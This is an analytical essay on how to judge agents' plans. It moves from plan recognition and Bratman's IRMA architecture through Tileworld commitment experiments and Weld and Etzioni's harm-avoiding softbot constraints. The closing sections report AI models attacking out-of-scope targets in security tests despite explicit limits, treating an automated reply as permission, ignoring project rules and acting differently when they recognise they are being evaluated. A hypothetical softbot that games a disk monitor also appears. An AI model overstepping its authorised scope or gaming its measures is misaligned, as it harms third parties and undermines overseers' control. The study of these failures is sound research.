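The observer may also be mistaken about what the user believes. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives formal versions of Pollack's verdicts that separate the two points of view. A plan is ill-formed if it reaches the goal according to the agent's beliefs, as the observer understands them, but not according to her own. It is incoherent if it reaches the goal according to neither. Shvo and colleagues prove that if she is right about which plans would work by the agent's beliefs, no such plan will look incoherent to her. So when a plan makes no sense to her, she may have misunderstood the agent. Perhaps Kathy is hanging upside down in gravity boots, as Pollack suggests, and the man has good reason to stand on his head. Shvo and colleagues recommend helping an agent whose plan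 is ill-formed, but questioning one whose plan seems incoherent.

Shvo and colleagues tested how much such a misunderstanding matters in 20 simulated problems. Eve needs help and sets off to where she believes Alice is, but Alice has moved. Bob watches and tries to infer which square of a grid Eve is heading for. When Bob knew that Eve had the wrong location, he ranked her true destination as most likely in 90% of problems after seeing a tenth of her actions, and in 100% after seeing three-tenths. When he wrongly thought she knew that Alice had moved, those figures fell to 10% and 15%. The test is small, and the researchers point out that other gaps in Bob's knowledge could affect his accuracy much more or much less. Bob was also right about where Alice was in both versions, so the test doesn't cover an observer who is wrong about the world.

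*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, a later paper by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, treats disagreement more symmetrically. An agent looks for actions that would bring its own view of a plan and another agent's into agreement. In their example, Alice believes that a medical kit is in room B and that Bob is going to fetch it from room A. She can tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A, or carry it there herself so that his plan works. The definition also allows her to adopt Bob's view.

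Agreement doesn't make a plan valid, though. In this framework, Alice can tell Bob anything she believes, and she assumes he will trust her. If the kit was in room A all along, she talks him out of a good plan, and the disagreement disappears because they are now both wrong. In a study with 40 people, researchers gave the participants a false belief, and none had a valid plan until a virtual assistant corrected it. All 40 had one afterwards. Because the assistant's information was always right, the study shows that people can use a correction but didn't test whether they can recognise a bad one.

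In the mail-file case, the observer can avoid much of this risk by giving her reason and making the warning conditional. She can supply the command and add that it won't keep Tom out if he is still the system manager. The user then learns what is wrong with his plan or, if Tom has changed jobs, can ignore the warning and tell her so.

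## The IRMA agent: keeping, completing and reconsidering plans

The mail-file user had to hold his plan only long enough to type a command. An agent that holds a plan for hours or weeks can also go wrong by dropping it too readily, sticking to it too long or never working out the details. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents an agent design meant to deal with these problems. The design, which became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), builds on Bratman's theory of intention.

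"Resource-bounded" means that the agent needs time to think, and the world may change in the meantime. Bratman and colleagues thought earlier research had mostly neglected this. Decision theorists described an agent that could work out the best action at every instant. Planning programs did take time to plan, but their designers assumed the world would not change until the program had finished. Some programs could replan after a failure, but their designers also assumed the world would not change during replanning. In IRMA, the agent's existing plans limit how much more thinking it needs to do.

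### Four demands on plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for an agent to plan ahead instead of deciding each thing when the time comes. Thinking takes time, and an agent that decides early isn't limited to the thinking it can do at the moment of action. The agent also has to coordinate with other people and among its own activities. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, his spouse can plan to meet him, and he can arrange his weekend around the flight.

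Plans can do this work only if they meet certain demands:

- **Consistency.** It must be possible to carry out all the agent's plans together in a world where its beliefs are true.
- **Means-end coherence.** As time passes, the agent must fill in its plans with whatever steps it believes it needs by then.
- **Stability.** The agent must not reopen its plans too easily, because constant reconsideration would save it no thinking.
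- **Partiality.** Plans should leave details open, because the agent can't foresee much of what will happen.

A plan can be partial because it covers only some of the day, or because it specifies an end but leaves the means open. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who has decided to pick up a book at the bookshop but not which route to take or which credit card to use. Leaving the means open makes a plan easier to combine with others. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy the book with cash, but may be consistent with a plan just to buy the book.

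Consistency and means-end coherence are both internal standards, so the mail-file plan could meet them even though it wouldn't keep Tom out.

### How IRMA handles an option

Suppose an IRMA agent has Bratman's plan to fly home on Sunday evening, but hasn't decided how to get from the hotel to the airport. A component called the *means-end reasoner* looks for ways to fill this gap. It can do this at any time, but it must once the plan is about to become incoherent. Here it proposes a cab, a bus and a limousine that leaves in the afternoon.

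Each option then goes through a *compatibility filter*. The agent also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the filter blocks the limousine but passes the cab and the bus, which can both leave after the meeting. In *deliberation*, the agent weighs the speed and convenience of the cab against its higher cost. The result is a new intention, which becomes part of the plan and constrains later choices.

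The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It could, for example, check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a fast filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that are compatible with them.

The agent still considers a blocked option if it meets the conditions of the *filter override*, which determine when the agent reopens an existing plan. Suppose the override lets through any option that saves at least $50. If the limousine costs $30 less than the cab, the agent never deliberates about it. If it costs $60 less, the agent weighs the saving against the meeting with the friend, and may still decide to keep the meeting.

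Options can also come from outside the agent's plans. An *opportunity analyser* proposes them when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, such as a friend offering a lift. These options go through the same filter and override.

### Five situations, and a robot called Rosie

Bratman and colleagues distinguish five situations that can arise when an option comes up, and split two of them according to whether deliberation is worth the time it takes. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a faulty display, and she assumes the picture tube has burnt out, so she plans to replace it and brings a new one. The table combines their classification with what Rosie finds when she arrives.

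| Situation | Option fits existing plans? | Override triggers? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Is deliberation worth it? | What Rosie finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The contrast is turned off, and she can turn it up |
| 1b | No | Yes | Yes | No | She can repair the old tube, which is slightly better than replacing it |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | She can repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again |
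| 3 | No | No | No | No | There is a spare tube, but hers is better |
| 4a | No | No | Yes | Yes | The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two is easy |
| 4b | No | No | Yes | No | The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would keep her from important work |
| 5 | Yes | Not needed | Perhaps | Not considered | (No example given) |

An agent is *cautious* when an option that conflicts with its plans triggers the override, and *bold* when such an option doesn't. Caution is worthwhile in situation 1a but not in 1b or 2, and boldness is worthwhile in 3 and 4b but not in 4a.

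In situation 4, Rosie installs the tube she brought, although she would have chosen the spare if she had stopped to think. An observer who compares only the tubes would conclude that she chose wrongly in both versions of the situation. But in 4b, the effort of comparing the tubes would have outweighed the benefit of the better one, so carrying on was the best thing she could do. Bratman and colleagues say that ending up in 4b is no reason to criticize a well-designed agent.

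Rosie's behavior in Situation 4a is harder to defend, because stopping to think would have been worth it. She could easily have had a better plan, and anyone judging this repair alone should say so. But that doesn't show that anything is wrong with how she decides when to reconsider.

### Judging the habit instead of the single case

Suppose comparing Rosie's tube with a spare always takes ten minutes. In nine repairs out of ten, her own tube is at least as good. In the other, the spare would save twelve minutes of later work. If she compares the tubes every time, she spends 100 minutes over ten repairs to save 12. If she never compares them, she misses a net gain of two minutes in one repair. Ignoring spares is the better habit, even though it puts her in situation 4a once in ten repairs. She can't make an exception for that one repair, because she can't identify it without spending the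 ten minutes on a comparison.

The best habit may differ from one choice to another. If new tubes are expensive and repairing the old one saves the equivalent of an hour in one case out of three, the average saving is 20 minutes. Spending ten minutes considering a repair is then worthwhile on average, although it changes nothing in two cases out of three.

A designer can adjust the override, but making it more sensitive leads to more wasted deliberation, making it less sensitive leads to more missed opportunities, and no setting avoids both. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains that the override has to take less computation than deliberation and so can't always predict what deliberation would decide. If it could, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive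 after too much wasted deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

Bratman applies similar reasoning to people, who seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan and mostly rely on habits of noticing problems. He calls such a habit reasonable if its expected long-term effect on satisfying the person's rational desires is good enough. If someone keeps to a plan because of a reasonable habit, it is reasonable for them not to reconsider, even when reconsidering would have led to a different choice.

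A habit of keeping plans also affects other people. When two friends plan to have lunch, each will make more effort to be there if the other rarely cancels. So the habit can be valuable even when reconsidering a plan would take no time.

### When the better option is obvious

Some new information settles whether an agent should reconsider a plan. If someone on the way to the theatre learns that the performance is cancelled, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes is impossible. If she hears that the play is even better than she thought, she has no reason to reconsider. Bratman's account of habits covers cases between these, such as finding that the tickets cost more than she expected or that she could attend a string quartet concert instead.

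The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report based on the agent's current beliefs. On this view, the agent has no reason to keep a plan once those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman objects that this overlooks the effort and disruption of reconsidering, which grow as an agent fits its other plans around an intention. By Sunday, changing his flight might mean changing his cab, his meeting with his friend and his spouse's evening.

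But on Bratman's account, an agent must reconsider its plan if it is obvious to the agent that doing so would be worth it, and the agent has no special reason to distrust its judgment. Keeping a plan that is obviously worth changing, just because the habit of keeping plans is good in general, would be like what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship". Smart was criticizing people who justify a rule by its good consequences and then follow it even when they can see that breaking it would do more good.

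Edward McClennen disagrees, and uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to explain why. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that causes some sickness but isn't lethal. In McClennen's version, a machine also checks whether the person is capable of acting on the intention. The money arrives in the morning, before it is time to drink. By the afternoon, drinking brings only sickness, so someone who follows Bratman's rule will not drink. The machine can detect this in advance, so that person never gets the money. McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who drinks the toxin because the policy of sticking to such plans earns the million.

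Bratman rejects this advice for people who think about their own reasons, because in the afternoon they can see that drinking does them no good. He suspects it may be right for AI designers, who can build in whichever strategy works best in the long run. A judge of such an agent would then have to assess the act of drinking, which is pointless by the afternoon, separately from the strategy that produced it, which is worth a million dollars.

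### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plans depends on its surroundings. Researchers tested this in Tileworld, a simulation that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear while it works, so it has to decide whether to continue with its current hole or switch to another.

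Cariani describes one way in which their agent could choose between holes. For a hole $h$ that needs $n$ tiles, the agent at position $a$ calculates a "likely value":

$$LV(h) = \frac{\mathrm{score}(h)}{\mathrm{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\mathrm{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Here $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the tiles it would use. The override compares only the scores. It triggers if the new hole is worth over $v$ points more than the current one, where the researcher chooses $v$.

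Suppose $v$ is 15 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 60 points. The hole is 5 steps away, and the tiles it needs are 3 and 2 steps from it, so its likely value is 60/15, or 4. A hole worth 80 points appears 10 steps away, with tiles 8 and 7 steps from it. The 20-point difference triggers the override, but this hole's likely value is only 80/40, or 2, so the agent keeps its plan (situation 2). Then a hole worth 70 points appears 2 steps away, needing one tile 2 steps from it. Its likely value is 70/6, or nearly 12, but the 10-point difference doesn't trigger the override, so the agent passes up a hole it would have chosen (situation 4). Setting $v$ to 5 would prevent this, but the agent would stop to think more often.

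The best-known experiments on commitment are by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991), who used a simplified Tileworld. They replaced the override with a timer and compared three kinds of agent. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold one only after completing its current intention, and a third after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

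In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack's group repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The original gave the agent little to deliberate about, so they added a need for fuel, stockpiles to build and extra points for matching a tile's shape to its hole. They tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered until it had completed its plan, while the least committed one stopped to assess every change it noticed.

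The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at all eleven rates except the slowest and the fastest. As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring some helps little. In a faster world, there are more options and less time, so ignoring some helps more. But the agent also finishes fewer of its tasks in a faster world, so ignoring a good option does more harm. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly every task.

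Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which cautious agents did better than bold ones. The studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. A bold agent that never reconsiders before finishing would keep walking towards a hole that had already disappeared, and this would happen more often in a fast-changing world. IRMA's filter only protects a plan from competing options, so an IRMA agent still has to give up a plan it believes it can't carry out. Pollack's fastest world may also have changed more slowly, relative to her agent, than Kinny and Georgeff's.

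These experiments show that an observer who counts only the good options an agent ignored will underrate commitment, because the time it saved is harder to see. They also show that the same habit can suit one environment and not another. They give no general figure for how often an agent should reconsider. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's theory gives the environment too small a role. He proposes "plasticity" as a further demand on plans, meaning that agents should adapt their plans to their surroundings, especially when unstable conditions often force agents to abandon intentions without reconsidering.

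A rule can take some account of the environment without much computation. Cariani describes an agent by Schut and colleagues that divides its average distance from all the squares by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. It carries on if the result is larger than its distance from the hole it intends to fill, and otherwise reconsiders. If its hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 12, one new hole gives 12, so it carries on, but three give 4, so it reconsiders. The rule ignores what the new holes are worth and how close they are. Cariani prefers a rule under which the agent reconsiders when an option looks good enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to check.

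Tileworld also makes the agent's task easier by showing it where everything is. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation in which an agent has to find its way from home to food every day. The food and barriers may move overnight, and the agent is unsure even of its own location. It may have to reconsider its plan because its map is wrong, even if no better option has appeared.

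### Does coherence give an agent a reason to act?

Bratman's early defence of his demands on plans is that agents with limited time get more of what they want if their plans are consistent, coherent and fairly stable. But this argument supports a general way of planning, and someone can still ask why she should be coherent in a particular case where coherence does her no good.

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Joseph Raz doubt that coherence in itself gives an agent any reason to act. Suppose a burglar intends to break into a house tonight and knows he needs a ladder. If his intention gave him a reason to fetch one, he could create reasons for bad actions by deciding to do them. He could also restore coherence by dropping the burglary, which is what he has most reason to do. Raz holds that someone who neglects the means to his ends is not reasoning properly, but that this doesn't add a reason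 to take those means. Kolodny argues that the apparent demand for consistency comes from ordinary reasons for and against each intention. If someone intends two things she can't do together, at least one intention is usually pointless, so she has a reason to drop it whether or not consistency matters in itself.

Bratman's reply draws on self-governance, which Makowski notes he connects with stability in his later work. To govern her own life, an agent needs a reasonably clear position on what she is trying to do. She lacks one if she intends to spend Sunday evening both on a plane and at a concert, or if she intends to fly but won't take any steps towards the airport. If she has a reason to govern her own life, she therefore has a reason to resolve the conflict now, even if her planning habits would serve her well anyway. Bratman doesn't have to say that the burglar should fetch the ladder,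 because the burglar can resolve the conflict by staying at home.

The reply answers the question about particular cases, but only for agents that have a reason to govern themselves. People plausibly have such a reason, but it is much less clear that Rosie does. Her designers don't need her to have one, because they want working terminals and an incoherent plan is unlikely to produce them.

A judge can therefore use coherence as a test without settling the dispute. The burglar who leaves without a ladder has a bad plan for getting into the house, because his own beliefs imply that it won't work. The judge can say this without implying that the burglar has any reason to improve the plan.

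### When a gap in a plan becomes a fault

By the standard of means-end coherence, a gap in a plan is a fault only once the agent believes that it should already have filled it. Until then, the judge should ask whether the agent can still complete the plan in time, and not reject it simply because something is missing.

Suppose Bratman has to be at the airport by 6:45 p.m. A cab takes 35 minutes, including the wait, and choosing how to travel takes five minutes. If $D$ is the deadline, $c$ the time that the quickest available option takes and $r$ the time needed to choose it, the latest moment to start choosing is:

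$$D - c - r$$

In this example, that time is 6:05 p.m. At noon, "get to the airport somehow after seeing my friend" is a good plan. At 5:30 it may be too late for the bus, but the plan is still good because he can take a cab. By 6:10 the same plan has failed.

The remaining option also has to fit his other plans. If he has spent all his cash at lunch and the cab driver takes only cash, he may have no way to complete the plan even at 5:30. A judge can't see this conflict in "have lunch" or "get to the airport somehow", and so has to look at how he might complete both.

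The formula gives different answers depending on whether the judge uses the agent's beliefs or the facts. Suppose the agent doesn't know that roadworks have lengthened the cab ride to 75 minutes. He actually had to start choosing by 5:25. At 5:45 he still believes he has 20 minutes to spare, so his plan is coherent, but he is already going to be late.

Rosie's original plan had no gap. She had identified a cause, chosen a remedy and brought the part, and everything fitted together given what she believed. But the contrast was turned off, so a new tube would probably have stayed as dark as the old one. She had to look at the terminal to discover this, because checking her plan for consistency and coherence could not have revealed it.

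## Agents that reach the goal but break a rule

Rosie's plan rested on a false assumption about the terminal, but an agent can also have the relevant facts right, reach its user's goal, and still do something the user would never have agreed to. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a *softbot*, or software robot, whose user tells it to reduce disk use below 90%. The softbot reaches this goal by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

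The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. The First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, takes priority over the Second, which requires robots to obey orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted real agents to put avoiding harm ahead of following orders too, and they worked out how a planning program could do this.

### A constraint that protects files

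Suppose the disk holds 100 megabytes and 93 are in use. The softbot considers deleting `paper.tex`, a 4-megabyte document with no copy on tape. Deleting it would bring disk use down to 89%, so the one-step plan "delete `paper.tex`" is valid by the definition used for Blocksworld.

The user can exclude this plan with a *dont-disturb* constraint, which gives a condition that the agent must not make false. With the names simplified, one of Weld and Etzioni's examples is:

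$$\text{dont-disturb}\bigl(\mathrm{OnTape}(f) \vee \mathrm{Exists}(f)\bigr)$$

The symbol $\vee$ means "or", and $f$ stands for any file. Each file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. In general, let $W_0$ be the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after step $j$. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every step $j$ and every way $\theta$ of filling in the variables in $C$:

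$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

Here $W \models C\theta$ means that the condition is true in $W$. So whatever was true of `paper.tex` at the start must still be true after each step.

The agent only has to avoid causing new violations. If the constraint is to keep certain files private and one of them is already public, the softbot doesn't have to make that file private, but it mustn't expose another. Constraints of this kind can never contradict one another, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

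### How the planner repairs a plan

A planner already has to check whether a new step would undo a fact that another step needs. Weld and Etzioni extend that check to the constraints. Before the planner adds an action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the two would conflict. Deleting `paper.tex` makes "`paper.tex` exists" false, which violates the constraint if the file isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

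- **Disavow** the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. Deleting a file that doesn't exist does no harm.
- **Confront** it, if the effect happens only under some condition that the planner can prevent. If a clean-up command deletes drafts only when a certain setting is on, the planner can make sure the setting is off.
- **Evade** it, by making another part of the constraint true. Here, that means getting `paper.tex` onto tape.
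- **Refuse** to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

The first two don't help with `paper.tex`, because the file exists and the command always deletes it. The planner must either archive the file first or leave it alone. The table shows how four plans turn out.

| Plan | Disk use afterwards | Below 90%? | Satisfies the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `paper.tex` | 89% | Yes | No |
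| Copy `paper.tex` to tape, then delete it | 89% | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a 2-megabyte mail file that is already on tape | 91% | No | Yes |
| Move `paper.tex` to a second disk | 89% | Yes | No |

If the tape drive were broken and there were nothing else to delete, the softbot should refuse the request. Weld and Etzioni accept this because dont-disturb constraints override orders.

### Tidying up afterwards

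Some conditions only need to be true again by the end. Suppose the user keeps old files compressed and asks the softbot to print one. It has to uncompress the file first, so dont-disturb would forbid the plan at step one. Weld and Etzioni's second constraint, *restore*, compares only the start with the final state $W_n$, and makes an exception for the goal $G$:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta$$

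The plan "uncompress, print, compress" satisfies restore. If the user had asked for the file to be left uncompressed, the goal would rule out compressing it again, and the softbot could skip that step.

Unlike dont-disturb, restore ranks below the user's orders. The planner first finds a plan for the goal and then tries to add clean-up steps. If a clean-up step proves impossible, the planner skips it and goes ahead with the rest. This can leave an unnecessary mess, because the first stage may choose an irreversible action when another would have worked as well and needed no clean-up. Weld and Etzioni say this didn't happen in the cases they investigated, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

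### What the constraints miss

Somebody has to write the list, and that is hard to do well. The softbot could replace the contents of `paper.tex` with a blank page, which would satisfy the constraint because the file would still exist, but the user's work would be gone. Deleting the file also satisfies the constraint if the tape holds only last month's version. Yet moving the file to a second disk violates it, at least if the model identifies files by their location, although the user would lose nothing.

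The planner also has to predict what its actions will do. Weld and Etzioni assume that the planner has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action's description lists all its effects. If the description of "empty the temporary folder" doesn't mention the drafts that the user keeps there, the planner finds no conflict. If the user saves a new document while the softbot is working, the constraint doesn't protect it, because the document didn't exist at the start.

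If every dont-disturb constraint outranks every order, a forgotten shopping list that nobody has archived could stop the softbot from freeing the space it needs for an urgent backup. A numerical measure of value would let the agent weigh keeping the list against making the backup. Weld and Etzioni avoid such measures because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the best one, but they leave open whether a method that needs less computation could handle trade-offs.

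Neither constraint covers harm through inaction, the second half of Asimov's First Law. Weld and Etzioni consider extending them so that the agent also prevents other people's mistakes. They expect users to find this extremely annoying, and an agent might neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers. They present the scheme as an illustration of the technical issues and don't claim it is the right way to represent harm.

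Users of current agents can write similar constraints in ordinary language. In November 2026, OpenAI published prompts for developers to use with its GPT-6.2 models. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This spares the user from listing every file that matters, but the model has to recognise which actions are irreversible. A prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner can't add an action without running the check.

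### Why should a rule count if the agent never adopted it?

A softbot with the constraint built in has adopted the rule, at least in a minimal sense. The hospital robot that takes the closed corridor behind the operating theatres has not, and neither has a softbot without the constraint. It may seem unfair to judge these agents' plans by a rule they haven't adopted.

A plan can fail the standard even when the agent isn't irrational to follow it. The hospital has closed the corridor to robots, so the robot's route through it breaks the rule, whatever the robot has in its memory. But whether the robot is irrational depends on how its goals, beliefs and choices fit together. Here they fit well, because it wants to deliver the parcel quickly and has picked the fastest way.

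People often make the first kind of claim about each other. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette apply even to someone who doesn't care about etiquette. If he answers a formal invitation in the wrong form, his answer is still incorrect. Foot treated whether he has any reason to get it right as a separate question.

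Bernard Williams gave a strict answer to that further question in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them, including their loyalties and projects as well as their desires. Deliberation can involve imagination as well as finding means to ends, and it corrects false beliefs. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. The mail-file user is in the same position, because the facts and his own wish to keep Tom out count against his plan.

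Williams illustrates a missing motivation with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams concludes that Owen has no such reason if nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist. Part of the argument is that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and a consideration that could never move Owen can't do that. Williams allows that we can still call someone in this position cruel or selfish, or say it would be better if he cared, without claiming that he is ignoring a reason he has.

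Replying to Williams in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Christine Korsgaard accepts that a reason must be able to move a rational person, but argues that how much this requirement excludes depends on what being rational involves. If there are principles that any rational person would accept on reflection, they give everyone reasons, whatever each person cared about beforehand. Williams would need a separate argument that no such principles exist.

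I think her reply is a good one as far as it goes, but it doesn't help much with the robot.

Someone would have to show that one of these principles covers closed corridors, and that a delivery robot can reflect on principles at all. A judge can fault the route without showing either.

### Judging an artefact by its purpose

Separating the two claims doesn't show which standards matter. Someone could invent a rule that robots may only turn left, and most of the robot's routes would break it. A judge needs a reason to apply the hospital's rule and not that one.

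One basis for judging such an agent is its purpose. In *Normativity* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that for some kinds of thing, the kind itself sets a standard for being a good one. A toaster that burns the bread is a bad toaster, and we can say so without supposing that it had a reason to do better. Similarly, people build hospital delivery robots to move supplies without disrupting the hospital. A route through the operating theatres defeats part of that purpose, even if the robot's software represents only the parcel and the ward.

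Judging a plan by the agent's purpose works well for the user's wishes but less well for other people's claims. If somebody builds an agent to defraud pensioners, a plan that takes their savings suits its purpose exactly, but the pensioners can still object, whatever the builder intended.

For rules that protect other people, the user's responsibility is a better basis for rejecting a plan. The hospital has authority over its corridors, and the pharmacist who sends a robot through them has to respect it. She couldn't excuse the trip by saying that the robot had never agreed to the rule, because the rule applies to her and she would be breaking it through the robot. She therefore has good grounds to reject the plan, and she doesn't need to settle whether the robot itself has any reason to obey.

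### The goal meant, the goal stated and the goal pursued

A general-purpose agent has no single purpose, so whether its plan is adequate depends largely on what its user asks for. The softbot's user *stated* the goal of getting disk use below 90%, but *meant* to have enough free space without losing any work. The goal the softbot *pursues* may differ from both. Suppose its designers trained it by rewarding low readings on a disk monitor, and it now pursues low readings. The same events can then meet one of these goals and fail another.

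| What happens | Stated goal: disk use below 90% | Meant goal: enough space, no work lost | Pursued goal: monitor shows below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The softbot deletes `paper.tex`, and the monitor shows 89% | Reached | Missed | Reached |
| It archives `paper.tex` before deleting it, and the monitor shows 89% | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| It does the same, but the monitor won't update until tomorrow | Reached | Reached | Missed for now |
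| It deletes the archived mail file, and 91% turns out to leave enough space | Missed | Reached | Missed |
| It deletes nothing, but the monitor breaks and shows 0% | Missed | Missed | Reached |

The first row alone isn't enough to tell what went wrong. The softbot may have done exactly what the user said, in which case a better request would have saved the file. Or it may give weight only to the reading, in which case a better request may not help. One way to find out is to add the missing condition to the request ("and don't delete anything that isn't on tape") and see whether the softbot still deletes the file.

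### Project rules for coding agents

Software developers often state such rules in advance, in a project file that tells coding agents things like how to name things or which tests to write. The agent loads this file at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents' changes to real projects followed these instructions. The study covered three agents (GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex) and 6,541 *commits*, or saved sets of changes, from 268 projects.

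A language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a short program to check each one. The researchers dropped instructions that were too vague, had no usable checking program or never applied to a commit, which left 2,053. Agents followed 54.4% of these in every commit checked, 37.3% in none and the remaining 8.3% in only some.

Some of this split comes from the method. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. But 86.2% of instructions with at least five commits were also at 0% or 100%, so small numbers don't fully explain the split. Errors in the checking programs may also contribute. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the programs and found that only 67 did what the instruction required. Some treated an example in the instructions as a literal requirement, which could make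 an agent fail every time. Many others reported compliance whenever they found nothing relevant to check, which could make an agent pass every time. These errors bias the results in opposite directions, so the true compliance rate could be higher or lower than the study's average of 59.8%.

The study shows that developers can't assume an agent will follow a rule just because they wrote it down. It can't show why an agent broke a rule. The agent may have misunderstood the rule, lost track of it or given it too little weight compared with finishing the task.

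Judges who saw only the result couldn't check some rules about how the agent should work. For example, "Run the linter" is a clear instruction to use a program that looks for errors, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did so.

### Staying within the scope of a security test

An agent that breaks a rule in a test of hacking ability may attack somebody else's computers, whereas breaking a naming rule is usually a nuisance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating in these tests as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, by a route that the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". This definition covers what the testers meant as well as what they stated. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it.

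Testers can easily fail to state a rule they intend agents to follow. In one AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the testers meant the agents to attack only a simulated network. The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. The agents also had live internet access, but OpenAI reports that nobody explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it. The model took two unsanctioned actions, and AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed.

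A later test makes that explanation less likely to be complete. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another language model simulated the entire environment, so no real systems were at risk, and the testers switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI then explicitly told GPT-6 Astra that it could target only the local systems on a list, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. An unstated wish can't explain those breaches, because the stated goal included the boundary.

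GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval. If it really believed it had permission, then a false belief caused the fault in its plan, as in the mail-file plan. But in some of these runs, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, so that excuse is weak.

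OpenAI's own test, reported in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, ranks the two newer models in the opposite order. The test gives the model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model goes beyond its authorised target.

| Model | AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack | OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |

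The tests used different tasks and counted different things. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model may complete more of the attacks it starts, so part of the rise could reflect greater skill. OpenAI built its test after a real breach by one of its agents, and a model that does well on it may still do badly in a less familiar situation. A score of 0% also doesn't prove that a model never oversteps. For example, a model with a true breach rate of about 3% could still show no breaches in 100 runs.

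Other evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on its safety testing, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports that they were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Evidently, models don't get better at respecting boundaries with every release, and one test isn't enough to establish how well a model respects them.

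A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave better than usual, because it expects the testers to be watching, or worse, because it expects no real harm. This is a weakness of all the simulated results, and AISI calls it the main limitation of its findings. The problem may be growing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

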